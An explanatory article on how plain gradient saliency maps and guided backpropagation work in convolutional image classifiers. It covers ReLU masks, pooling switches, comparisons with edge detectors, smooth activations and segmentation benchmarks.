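# Do gradient saliency and guided backpropagation maps track objects or edges?

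## The two maps and the question about them

A saliency map shows how strongly an image classifier's output responds to each pixel of its input. Researchers use these maps to try to learn why a neural network gave a photograph its label. Two of the simplest kinds are the plain gradient map (also called Network Saliency, vanilla backpropagation or SaliNet) and guided backpropagation. Both need only one backward pass through a trained network. The plain gradient map usually looks like speckles clustered around the main object. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines and texture, with much of the background missing.

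Two findings show why that drawing should not be read, without further checks, as the evidence on which the network based its answer. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) reported that both maps pick out the foreground object more or less regardless of which class one asks about. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network, produces strikingly similar pictures. These findings raise the question of whether the maps track objects, edges or the decision, and answering it requires knowing exactly what the two methods compute.

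### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The network computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, most of them built from the same few operations.

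The first layer of this network is convolutional. It slides filters, which are small blocks of weights measuring 7 by 7 pixels, across the image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right gives a large number where a bright area meets a dark one, and roughly zero on a uniform patch. The layer has 96 filters, whose weights come from training, and each produces its own grid of responses, called a feature map.

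Every response then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Some layers then apply max pooling, which divides the feature map into small windows, 3 by 3 in this case, and keeps only the largest value in each.

The next layer does the same to the feature maps of the layer below, so that its filters combine simple patterns into larger ones. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer of their network responds to corners and to meetings of edge and colour, and the fifth to whole objects such as dogs and keyboards. At the top, fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit below, turn the last feature maps into one raw score per class. Such a raw score $S_c$ for class $c$ is a logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

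$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Saliency maps usually start from a class's logit, its score before softmax, rather than its probability. The probability of "dog" can rise because the score for "dog" rises or because the score for "cat" falls. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using logits to synthesise images typical of a class, and they also used logits for their saliency maps.

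### The derivative with respect to a pixel

The plain gradient map comes from that same paper by Simonyan and colleagues. They motivate it with a classifier much simpler than a neural network, one in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as a single list of numbers, $w_c$ holds one weight per number and $b_c$ is a constant. Each weight is the derivative of the score with respect to its pixel, so a small change to a pixel with a large weight moves the score a lot. The weights are the same for every image.

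A deep network has no such fixed weights, because the effect of one pixel depends on all the others. But near one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum still approximates it well, with the derivatives at that image as the weights:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

For a network made only of convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the approximation is exact as long as the change is too small to switch any ReLU on or off or to alter which value is largest in any pooling window. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their derivatives, with the largest belonging to the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. They said that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object, but this is an expectation about trained networks that the mathematics does not guarantee.

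Sensitivity also differs from contribution. Suppose a pixel in the linear classifier has weight 3 and value 0. It adds nothing to the score, yet its derivative is 3. The derivative measures how much a small change in the pixel would change the score, not how much of the current score comes from that pixel.

Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass. It starts at the chosen score with the number 1 and works down layer by layer, multiplying at each layer by the effect of the layer's input on its output. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto trace this through a network small enough to work out by hand. With numbers added, the input could be three pixels with the values 1, 2 and 4, and the one filter could have the weights −1 and 2. The filter fits in two positions. On the first two pixels it gives −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and on the last two −1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 6. Both results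 are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and max pooling keeps the 6 as the score.

In the backward pass, pooling sends a signal of 1 to the second position, which had the larger value, and 0 to the first. The ReLU at the second position was active, so the signal passes through. The convolution multiplies it by the filter weights, which gives −1 for the middle pixel and 2 for the last. The first pixel gets 0, so the result is (0, −1, 2). This matches what happens when each pixel is changed slightly. Raising the last pixel from 4 to 4.1 raises the score from 6 to 6.2, raising the middle pixel from 2 to 2.1 lowers it from 6 to 5.9, and a small change to the first pixel has no effect.

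Training a network uses the same procedure for another purpose. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference and applies guided backpropagation to a system that answers questions about pictures. Training takes derivatives with respect to the weights, to improve them, and starts from the correct answer. Computing a saliency map leaves the weights fixed, takes derivatives with respect to the pixels, and starts from the network's prediction or any other output the user picks.

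How much does the backward pass know about the photograph? Less than one might think. Mahendran and Vedaldi went through the layer types one at a time. To reverse a convolution or a fully connected layer, backpropagation multiplies by the same weights in transposed arrangement, and for that it needs nothing from the image. At a ReLU it needs the ReLU mask, a record of which units were active for this image. At a pooling layer it needs the pooling switch, the record of which position won in each window. They call the masks and switches together the bottleneck information. The pixel values themselves never enter. In the three-pixel network the values 10, 20 and 40 would give exactly the same map as 1, 2 and 4, since the same units are active and the same position wins. (AlexNet, an older network that appears in many of these experiments, also contains normalisation layers, which complicate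 this a little. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the way one reverses them makes little difference to the results.)

### Three rules at a ReLU

The plain gradient map and guided backpropagation differ in a single step, which is clearest in comparison with DeconvNet, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus. They wanted to know which pattern in an image excites a given unit deep inside the network, so they set all other units in that layer to zero and ran the activity back down to the pixels. At each layer, DeconvNet puts the values back where the pooling switches recorded the maxima, sets negative values to zero, and then applies the transposed filters. Zeiler and Fergus justified the middle step by arguing that feature maps after a ReLU never contain negative numbers, so a valid reconstruction should not either. This argument is about what a reconstruction should look like, not how the pixels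 affect the unit.

Simonyan and colleagues then compared DeconvNet with backpropagation and found that the two treat convolution and pooling the same way and differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks a signal if the unit was inactive in the forward pass, whatever the signal's sign, while DeconvNet blocks any negative signal, whether or not the unit was active.

Guided backpropagation blocks a signal at a ReLU if either the unit's forward input or the backward signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* after building a network without max pooling. DeconvNet had no switches to work from in that network and no longer produced sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. They reasoned that negative signals belong to units that lower the activation being studied, and that blocking these signals keeps those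 units from affecting the image. When they added pooling to the trained network for comparison, guided backpropagation gave equally good images with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. DeSaliNet, the version that Mahendran and Vedaldi use, combines the same two ReLU steps and is nearly identical.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put all three rules into one notation. Let $y$ be the number that entered the ReLU in the forward pass, $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back, and $T$ the signal that the ReLU hands down. In a slightly simplified form:

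$$T = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[y>0]\; R & \text{plain gradient} \\ \mathbb{1}[R>0]\; R & \text{DeconvNet} \\ \mathbb{1}[y>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R>0]\; R & \text{guided backpropagation} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and for 0 otherwise. The factor $\mathbb{1}[y>0]$ is the ReLU mask. The factor $\mathbb{1}[R>0]$ is the backward ReLU. Four units are enough to show all the cases:

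| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $y$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above $R$ | 1 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient row is a derivative, as the same numbers show. If the score is 1 times the output of the first ReLU, plus 4 times the second, minus 2 times the third, minus 3 times the fourth, the inputs in the table give 2 + 0 − 6 − 0 = −4. Raising the input of unit 3 from 3 to 3.1 lowers the score by 0.2, matching the −2 in the plain gradient row, but guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both have a 0 there. Raising the input of unit 2 from −1 to −0.9 doesn't change the score, because the unit is still inactive, but DeconvNet has a 4 there. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet "do not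 compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

Guided backpropagation discards some of the evidence for a class as well as the evidence against it. Suppose a pixel suppresses a hidden unit that in turn suppresses the score. Brightening the pixel then raises the score, and the plain gradient reflects this, since a signal of −3 at the unit times a weight of −2 gives +6 at the pixel. Guided backpropagation sets the −3 to zero at the ReLU, so the pixel receives nothing through that unit. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, gives the general condition that a pixel stands out only if some path leads from it to the output along which every ReLU was active and every partial derivative is positive. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because signals from several paths are added before the backward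 ReLU is applied, and a strong negative signal can cancel the rest.

The backward ReLU also affects comparisons between two classes. Plain backpropagation is linear in its starting signal, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note, so the map for "dog minus cat" is exactly the map for "dog" minus the map for "cat". The backward ReLU breaks this linearity. If an active unit receives the signal 3 from "dog" and 5 from "cat", subtracting the guided maps gives −2 at that unit, but running guided backpropagation from the difference between the two scores gives 0. A guided map has no simple interpretation in terms of what would change one class's score or the difference between two.

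### From signed numbers to a picture

The backward pass ends with three signed numbers for each pixel, one per colour channel. Guided backpropagation also produces negative numbers, because there is no ReLU between the first convolution and the pixels. In the three-pixel network above, it gives (0, −1, 2), the same as the plain gradient. Screens can't show negative brightness, so whoever draws the map has to choose how to turn the numbers into a picture.

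Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values of each pixel's three colour derivatives and keep the largest. A pixel with derivatives 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.7. This discards the colour and the sign, which shows whether more green would have raised or lowered the score. For the examples in their paper, they also average the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, which smooths the result. Adebayo and colleagues show their maps both with absolute values and in a "diverging" display that gives positive and negative values different colours. Mahendran and Vedaldi keep the sign and use an S-shaped function to squeeze the values into the displayable range, so zero appears as mid-grey.

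Software then commonly rescales the values to a range from 0 to 1, colours them from blue to red and lays the result over the photograph (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*). If it rescales each map separately, the strongest pixel always comes out red, however small its derivative was. Two class scores whose derivatives have the same pattern but differ tenfold in size would then give identical pictures.

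Rescaling also affects how empty the background looks. Mahendran and Vedaldi raised the values of one DeSaliNet map to the power 0.1, which shows a pixel with a thousandth of the maximum value at half brightness. The response covered a much larger part of the image than was visible in the original picture, because it was too weak to see at the margins. The map was for a unit in a pooling layer, whose field of view is limited, so it doesn't show how much background a map for a class score hides, but it is a good reason to check the values before calling a region blank.

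### Objects, edges and decisions

"Does the map track objects or edges?" runs together three things that one can find out separately.

A map has foreground selectivity if it is strong on the main object and weak on the background. Anyone with a hand-drawn outline of the object can measure this by computing how much of the map falls inside the outline, without knowing how the network reached its answer.

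Another question is what form the map takes where it is strong. It might fill the object evenly, trace its contours, or scatter speckles over it. The natural comparison here is with the output of an edge detector on the same photograph. A map can lie entirely on the object and consist only of its edges, so "objects" and "edges" are not mutually exclusive answers.

Most users mainly want to know whether the map depends on the network's decision. Testing this requires keeping the photograph the same while changing the decision. One test is to compute the map for a different class score, and the amount the map changes is its class sensitivity. Another is to scramble the network's weights. The two tests can give different results. The ReLU masks reflect filters that the network learned in training, so a map might change when the weights do and still be the same for "dog" as for "cat". Such a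 map would contain information about what the network's filters respond to, but not about why one class scored highest.

That difference shows up in an experiment by Zeiler and Fergus. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, at each position, the activity of the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. In a picture with several objects, that feature map responded to people's faces, but the class probability dropped when the square covered the dog. In another, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on a car, but covering the wheel lowered the class probability most. Units in a network respond to many things that a given decision does not depend on.

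A map's appearance cannot settle whether it correctly explains a network's decision, as two cases show. Ayyar and colleagues recount an example from Ribeiro and colleagues in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. If a map of such a photograph outlined the animal and left the snow blank, it would consist of edges and lie on the object, but it would be wrong about the decision. Now suppose a different network tells zebras from horses by their stripes. Because stripes are edges, a faithful map of what that network uses would also be an edge drawing on the animal, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it for looking like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here. Viewers already believe that the outline of a dog is what makes it a dog, so a map that shows the outline seems right to them.

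A map must change when the class or the weights change to explain what depends on them, but a map that changes may still highlight the wrong pixels. For example, random noise generated anew for each class would change with the class but explain nothing. Detecting this error requires images in which the part that determines the decision is known beforehand.

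## Switching parts of the backward pass on and off

A backward pass can include or leave out the ReLU mask, the backward ReLU and the pooling switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried every combination to find out which components produce the sharp outlines and which produce the empty background. They found that the two effects come largely from different components.

### Eight reversed networks

They treat the backward pass as a separate network that starts at a chosen unit and ends at the pixels. At each ReLU, this network can apply the mask, the backward ReLU, both or neither. At each max-pooling layer, it can use the switches or always put the signal in the centre of the window, which requires no record of the photograph. Combining the four ReLU options with the two pooling options gives eight networks. Earlier work had used only three: the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation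 (here in the form of DeSaliNet).

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran all eight versions of the backward pass from the same unit, the one in the last pooling layer that responded most strongly to a photograph of a trilobite, and compared the resulting images.

| Treatment of the ReLU | With pooling switches | Always to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and backward ReLU | DeSaliNet: crisp edges | Edges still clear |
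| Backward ReLU only | DeconvNet: edges, less sharp | Nothing from the photograph enters |
| Mask only | Plain gradient: fuzzy patch | No clear edges |
| Neither | No clear edges | Nothing from the photograph enters |

The backward ReLU made the largest difference. None of the four networks without it recovered the edges of the object, and adding it to the plain gradient was enough to turn a fuzzy patch into a drawing of those edges. The masks had the next largest effect, making the drawing much sharper. The switches added only a little clarity. Mahendran and Vedaldi thought the network with the mask and the backward ReLU but no switches gave an arguably crisper picture than DeconvNet, which has the switches but no mask.

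Two cells of the table follow from the construction alone. The backward ReLU is a fixed rule that uses no information from the image. If a reversed network has neither masks nor switches, the photograph can affect the result only through the choice of the starting unit, so any two photographs with the same starting unit give the same picture. The backward ReLU therefore can't restore the edges of a particular photograph without masks or switches to supply them. This also explains why DeconvNet failed without switches but guided backpropagation did not in the experiments of Springenberg and colleagues.

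Deleting negative signals brings back edges because those signals would otherwise cancel positive ones. Suppose two units look at the same two pixels through the same filter, (−1, 1), which responds to a step from dark to bright. Both are active, but one raises the score and the other lowers it, so they receive the signals 2 and −2. The plain gradient adds 2 × (−1, 1) to −2 × (−1, 1) and gets (0, 0). The backward ReLU removes the −2, which leaves (−2, 2), a dark pixel next to a bright one, as in the photograph. The guided map therefore shows an edge that the network detected, even though its net effect on this score was zero. Real filters are rarely identical, so in practice the plain gradient's cancellation is partial and leaves speckles instead of a blank.

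The 2016 paper is inconsistent about which network produced these pictures. The caption names VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, while the text names AlexNet, which has five. Mahendran's doctoral thesis, *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), reprints the experiment with two more photographs and names VGG-16 in both the caption and the text, so VGG-16 is probably right. The caption also mentions normalisation layers, which AlexNet has and VGG-16 lacks, but this may be a leftover. The depth matters somewhat because a deeper network applies the masks and the backward ReLU more times, so an effect that is strong in VGG-16 could be milder in AlexNet.

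### The masks and the foreground

A unit in the last pooling layer responds to only part of the photograph, so the trilobite pictures are a poor test of foreground selectivity. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore also started from the class scores, which depend on the entire image. In VGG, the plain gradient and DeSaliNet both emphasised foreground objects, such as people's faces, while DeconvNet responded almost uniformly across the photograph. Their segmentation scores on several thousand images were consistent with this, as DeconvNet did about as well as a fixed blob in the middle of the picture.

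DeconvNet and DeSaliNet differ only in the mask, so it is reasonable to attribute the contrast between their pictures to it. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that foreground selectivity requires both the switches and the masks. Their comparison doesn't support the claim about switches, because all three methods in it used them, and nobody tested whether removing them brought the background back.

A plausible mechanism is that a ReLU mask can delete a signal, while a pooling switch can only move it. If a signal of 5 arrives at a pooling window over grass, the switch sends the 5 to one position in the window, so the grass still receives it. At a ReLU, the signal is deleted if the unit was inactive in the forward pass. If the filters in the upper layers respond mostly to parts of objects, most of their units over the grass will be inactive, and the masks will mostly confine the signal to the object.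 The masks are set in the forward pass, before a class is chosen, so they don't depend on that choice.

### Changing the unit and keeping the masks

If the masks and switches from the forward pass largely determine the picture, the choice of starting unit should matter little. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this by running a photograph of a house through AlexNet once and keeping the masks and switches. With each of the three methods, they then ran the backward pass from three starting points in both the last pooling layer and the class scores: the most active unit, a second unit picked at random (among those that gave a picture at all), and a random mixture of all units with positive weights.

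The pictures barely differed, and those that started from the class scores differed least. This makes sense because two class scores send different signals into the layer below, but both sets of signals then go through the same filters, masks and switches. The further the starting layer is from the pixels, the more of this processing the two pictures share.

The result undermines the use for which Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet. For each unit, they searched a large collection for the photographs to which it responds most strongly and ran DeconvNet on those. For a unit that responds to dogs, the search returns photographs of dogs, and the backward pass produces an image of a dog. Starting from another unit would produce much the same dog, so the information about the unit comes from the search, even though the image appears to confirm it. Mahendran had wanted to apply these methods to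 a network he had trained on video, but he gave up the idea for this reason and instead used a method that synthesises an image to excite the unit. This method starts from random noise, so no well-chosen photograph has set the masks in advance, and the masks change as the image does.

Another part of the apparent selectivity comes only from the unit's limited field of view, which is why pictures that start from the last pooling layer show a patch of the photograph with blank surroundings. Mahendran and Vedaldi removed all masks and switches from the backward pass through VGG-16 and replaced the filter weights with random numbers. The response still had a limited extent, though nothing from the photograph or from training was left to produce it. It fades towards the sides because fewer paths lead there. When a signal goes back through two layers with filters three positions wide, it reaches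 five positions, by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths respectively. More layers make the difference between the middle and the sides even larger. That is why raising the values to the power 0.1 revealed a much wider response than the original picture had shown.

Mahendran and Vedaldi printed the results of the swap for one photograph and judged the likeness by eye. They refer to many more examples in their supplementary material, but they give no score for how similar two maps are. They also rescaled each map separately before printing it, which hides any difference in the overall size of their values.

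Two plain gradient maps can also look like the same fuzzy patch when their positive and negative speckles are unrelated pixel by pixel, because the same masks let them through in the same region. The swap therefore gives good evidence that the place of the response hardly depends on the class, but much weaker evidence that the derivatives hardly depend on it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) measured something close to this on 1,000 photographs with ResNet50, a later ReLU network. Its score for the similarity between the plain gradient maps of the target class and a random other class averaged only 0.03, although it varied widely between photographs. The DeSaliNet pictures are less open to this doubt because their similarity extends to individual outlines.

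*Salient deconvolutional networks* concluded that these methods characterise individual units poorly. Vedaldi later worded this more cautiously. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), which he co-wrote, says only that backpropagation methods "may capture average network properties" and may fail to characterise individual outputs. Later experiments give conflicting results on how far this applies to the plain gradient.

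### How much of the photograph the masks and switches hold

One of the experiments did produce numbers. Mahendran and Vedaldi adapted a method by Dosovitskiy and Brox, who had trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from another network's output. In the adapted version, the reconstructing network gets the output $\phi(x)$ for the photograph $x$ and also a record $r(x)$, which contains the masks, the switches or both. Training adjusts its weights $W$ to bring the squared error over all pixels as low as possible:

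$$E(r) = \min_{W} \left\lVert \phi^{\dagger}\big(\phi(x),\, r(x);\, W\big) - x \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi^{\dagger}$ is the reconstructing network, and a lower error means a more informative record. On photographs not used in training, the error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and 46% lower with both than with masks alone. The error with both was 15% lower than with switches alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi give no figure for a network with neither, so one can't tell how much the masks improve on the output by itself.

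It seems odd that the switches hold more information about the photograph, since the masks matter more for both sharpness and the foreground. The amount of raw data doesn't explain this, because the masks contain more of it. For a two-by-two window, a switch records one of four positions, which takes two bits, while the masks for those four units take four bits. Networks also usually have more ReLU layers than pooling layers.

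A better explanation is that the pixel error depends heavily on position. Pooling discards the exact position of each response, and the switches restore it. An edge two pixels out of place adds error both where it is missing and where it shouldn't be. A mask shows only roughly where a filter fired, and much of it is redundant because neighbouring units often have the same mask value.

The design of the reconstructing network probably also contributes. It copies the structure of the reversed networks, so it can use a switch to place a value but can use a mask only to delete one. A different kind of network might get more out of the masks. The percentages therefore measure only how useful the switches and masks are to this kind of network, not how much information they contain.

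Reconstruction and selectivity also require different information. A good reconstruction includes the grass as well as the dog, so the position of every blade helps. A map that favours the dog has to leave out the grass, and a crude record of where the upper filters were inactive is more useful for this than an exact record of where everything was.

### The comparison with Fourier phase

None of this requires the backward pass to use the strength of any unit's response. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a property of the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. If one replaces all the amplitudes with random numbers, keeps the phases and adds the waves up again, the resulting image looks odd, but the original edges are still recognisable and one can see what it depicts.

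Phase determines both a wave's position and its sign. If a wave repeats every 8 pixels, changing its phase by a quarter of a cycle moves it by 2 pixels. Half a cycle moves it by 4 pixels and puts bright bands where the dark ones were, which is the same as multiplying the wave by −1.

In the reversed networks, the switches determine where each filter appears in the final picture. The filter's sign, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call polarity, depends on the backward ReLU. Because this ReLU lets only positive signals through, each contributing filter appears the right way round, dark where it responds to dark and bright where it responds to bright. In the plain gradient, many filters appear with dark and bright swapped, and these interfere with the rest.

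To illustrate the comparison, Mahendran and Vedaldi started DeSaliNet and DeconvNet from random positive numbers instead of a unit. The results resembled the phase-only image, with the structure of the photograph intact. This is a striking demonstration of how little the starting signal matters, but the comparison remains an analogy. Phase and amplitude together determine an image exactly, and no such theorem links the masks and switches to the unit activities. The backward ReLU, moreover, isn't information about the photograph at all, while every phase is. (Mathematical proofs that guided backpropagation recovers the image came two years later and took a different route.)

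### Networks without a ReLU

Everything so far depends on units that are either on or off, and many current image networks don't have them. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Of the networks it tests, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use a smooth function called GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use a similar one, SiLU, and ResNet101 still uses ReLUs. MobileNetV4 uses both smooth activations and ReLUs.

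GELU multiplies its input $y$ by a gate $\Phi(y)$, which is the probability that a standard normal random number lies below $y$. The gate rises smoothly from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by the derivative, which has two terms:

$$\frac{d}{dy}\, y\,\Phi(y) = \Phi(y) + y\,\Phi'(y)$$

The first term is the gate itself, a softened version of the ReLU mask. The second arises because the gate moves when the input does. The four units from the earlier comparison of ReLU rules show what changes:

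| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $y$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above $R$ | 1 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Plain gradient with ReLU | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| GELU, gate term only | 0.98 | 0.63 | −2.00 | −0.07 |
| GELU, both terms | 1.09 | −0.33 | −2.02 | 0.26 |

A ReLU would have blocked the gradient at units 2 and 4, but GELU doesn't switch them off completely and lets a little through with its sign flipped. This is the correct derivative, because GELU falls slightly before it rises.

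With GELU, the backward pass also uses more information from the photograph. Under a ReLU, inputs of 0.1 and 1 have the same effect on the backward signal, while GELU multiplies the signal by 0.58 for the first and 1.08 for the second. Because this factor varies with the input, the map depends on the strengths of the responses as well as their positions, and the comparison with phase is no longer justified.

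Guided backpropagation has no obvious counterpart for GELU networks. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) writes its rule as a mask followed by a backward ReLU. The order of these two steps makes no difference with ReLU units, but it does with GELU. If the derivative is applied first, unit 4 turns its incoming −3 into 0.26, which the backward ReLU lets through. If the backward ReLU is applied first, unit 4 gives 0, but unit 2 turns its incoming 4 into −0.33, and this negative signal continues downwards. Anyone who reports a guided map for a GELU network should say which order they used.

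In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how much the corner of the ReLU was rounded off. They rounded it by blurring the function with a Gaussian, which makes its derivative a pure soft gate, without the second term that GELU has. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ten training runs each, networks with sharper corners had plain gradient maps with more fine grain on average. They argue that this grain reflects a real reliance of ReLU networks on fine detail, not noise, and that methods that smooth it away, among which they count the removal of negative gradients, explain a different function from the one the network computes.

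Since those networks trained with different activations, they also learned different weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the masks. Satkiewicz and colleagues come closer. They left trained networks as they were and softened the ReLU masks and the pooling switches in the backward pass only. On ResNet50, a measure of how much the map changes under small changes to the photograph fell from 0.95 to 0.12. On mosaics of several photographs, the share of the map on photographs of the target class rose from 0.63 to 0.75. So a good part of the speckle depends on hard on-off decisions in the backward pass. The softer map isn't necessarily truer, because it is no longer the derivative, and a softened gate changes less from one image to the next almost by construction. They also softened masks and switches together, so their result can't separate the two as the eight-way comparison did.

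Vision transformers, which cut the photograph into square patches and exchange information between them, have more parts of the backward pass to switch on and off. Attention weights, which the network computes afresh for every photograph, set how much each patch takes from each of the others. In the backward pass, they act much like the masks. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative of every layer, as shown above for GELU, into two terms. The first is what the layer does to its input with gates and attention weights held fixed, and the second is how those gates and weights would change with the input. *DAVE* discards the second term because it can amplify tiny changes in the input. Satkiewicz and colleagues dropped the same term in a transformer, and results improved in 13 of 20 comparisons and got worse in five. The gain was less uniform than on the ReLU networks,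 where 33 of 40 comparisons improved.

Wróbel and colleagues' complete method scored between 51% and 66% on four transformers in a test of whether the strongest response falls on the right object, compared with 30% to 33% for the gradient multiplied by the input. But the complete method also averages over small rotations and added noise, so the scores don't show what dropping the second term achieves on its own. In their pictures, maps made with only that term removed still contain a grid along the patch borders. This grid is largely the same for every photograph and comes from the architecture, like the blob that remained when VGG-16 had random weights.

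## How well the maps overlap annotated objects

So far, the evidence for foreground selectivity has come from looking at a few pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured it. They used each map to cut the main object out of a photograph automatically, then compared the cut-out with a hand-drawn outline.

### Cutting out the object

The photographs and outlines came from Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari (2014), in *ImageNet Auto-Annotation with Segmentation Propagation*. They paid online workers to outline the main object in ten random images from each of 446 ImageNet categories, all animals or instruments. After they discarded images without a good outline, 4,276 images in 445 categories remained.

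For each photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi found the class with the highest score anywhere in the picture and ran the backward pass from it. They kept the largest absolute colour value at each pixel and gave the resulting map to GrabCut, a segmentation algorithm. GrabCut normally relies on a person to mark roughly where the object is. Here the map did that job. Strong pixels supplied a sample of the object's colours, and weak pixels a sample of the background's. The algorithm then labels every pixel $p$ as object or background by looking for the labels $l$ with the lowest total cost. In its usual form, the cost is

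$$E(l) = \sum_p -\log P(c_p \mid l_p) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(p,q)} \mathbb{1}[l_p \neq l_q]\; e^{-\beta \lVert c_p - c_q \rVert^2}$$

where $c_p$ is the pixel's colour, the second sum runs over neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constants. The first term is high when a pixel's colour is unusual for its label. The second charges for every place where the label changes between two pixels of similar colour, so the outline tends to settle on edges in the photograph.

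The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the cut-out $A$ and the hand-drawn mask $B$ share, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the object covers 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image and the cut-out covers 120, of which 80 are on the object. Their union has 140 pixels, so the IoU is 80/140, or 57%. Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label, would be 94%. An empty cut-out would still have a pixel accuracy of 90%, but its IoU would be 0, so Guillaumin and colleagues consider IoU the more realistic measure, especially for small objects.

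| Source of the cut-out | IoU, AlexNet | IoU, VGG-16 | Pixel accuracy, AlexNet | Pixel accuracy, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.07 | 56.33 | 82.82 | 82.45 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.57 | 56.25 | 82.31 | 83.29 |
| DeconvNet | 48.26 | 48.16 | 75.85 | 76.52 |

Two further methods use neither network. A fixed Gaussian blob in the middle of the picture, also refined with GrabCut, reached an IoU of 46.27 and a pixel accuracy of 78.97. The method of Guillaumin and colleagues reached 57.3 and 84.4. It used much more supervision, including hand-drawn masks from another dataset and boxes around the object in 60,000 images, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi used networks trained on class labels alone, plus 98 segmented images to settle details of the procedure.

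The blob reaches 46.27 without using the photograph, so the two maps' results are less impressive than they first appear, though each map takes only one backward pass. People tend to put the subject in the middle of a picture, so anything that favours the middle will overlap with the subject. The plain gradient's score of 57 is only about 11 points higher than the blob's. DeconvNet scores 2 points higher than the blob on IoU but 3 points lower on pixel accuracy, which is why Mahendran and Vedaldi say that it lacks foreground selectivity.

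Some of the maps' advantage may also come from the architecture, which can by itself make the response weaker towards the sides of the image. The comparison doesn't include a map from a network with random weights, which would have been a useful control for this.

### The part played by GrabCut

Guillaumin and colleagues' centre baseline, which started GrabCut from a window in the middle of the image, scored 24.0. Mahendran and Vedaldi's blob contains essentially the same information but scored 46.27. Changing how GrabCut receives the information that the object is probably in the middle therefore raised the score by 22 points, twice the gain from replacing the blob with the plain gradient. Because the two teams set up GrabCut differently, it would be unwise to read much into the near tie with the more heavily supervised method.

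Guillaumin and colleagues also measured how much GrabCut adds, using rough masks copied from similar-looking images in three ways. With a fixed threshold and no GrabCut, the masks had IoUs of 21.4, 23.9 and 42.1. After GrabCut refined them, the IoUs were 29.0, 40.0 and 52.0. The gap between the two weaker masks grew from 2.5 points to 11, so the gap between two maps' scores after GrabCut may not match the gap between the maps themselves.

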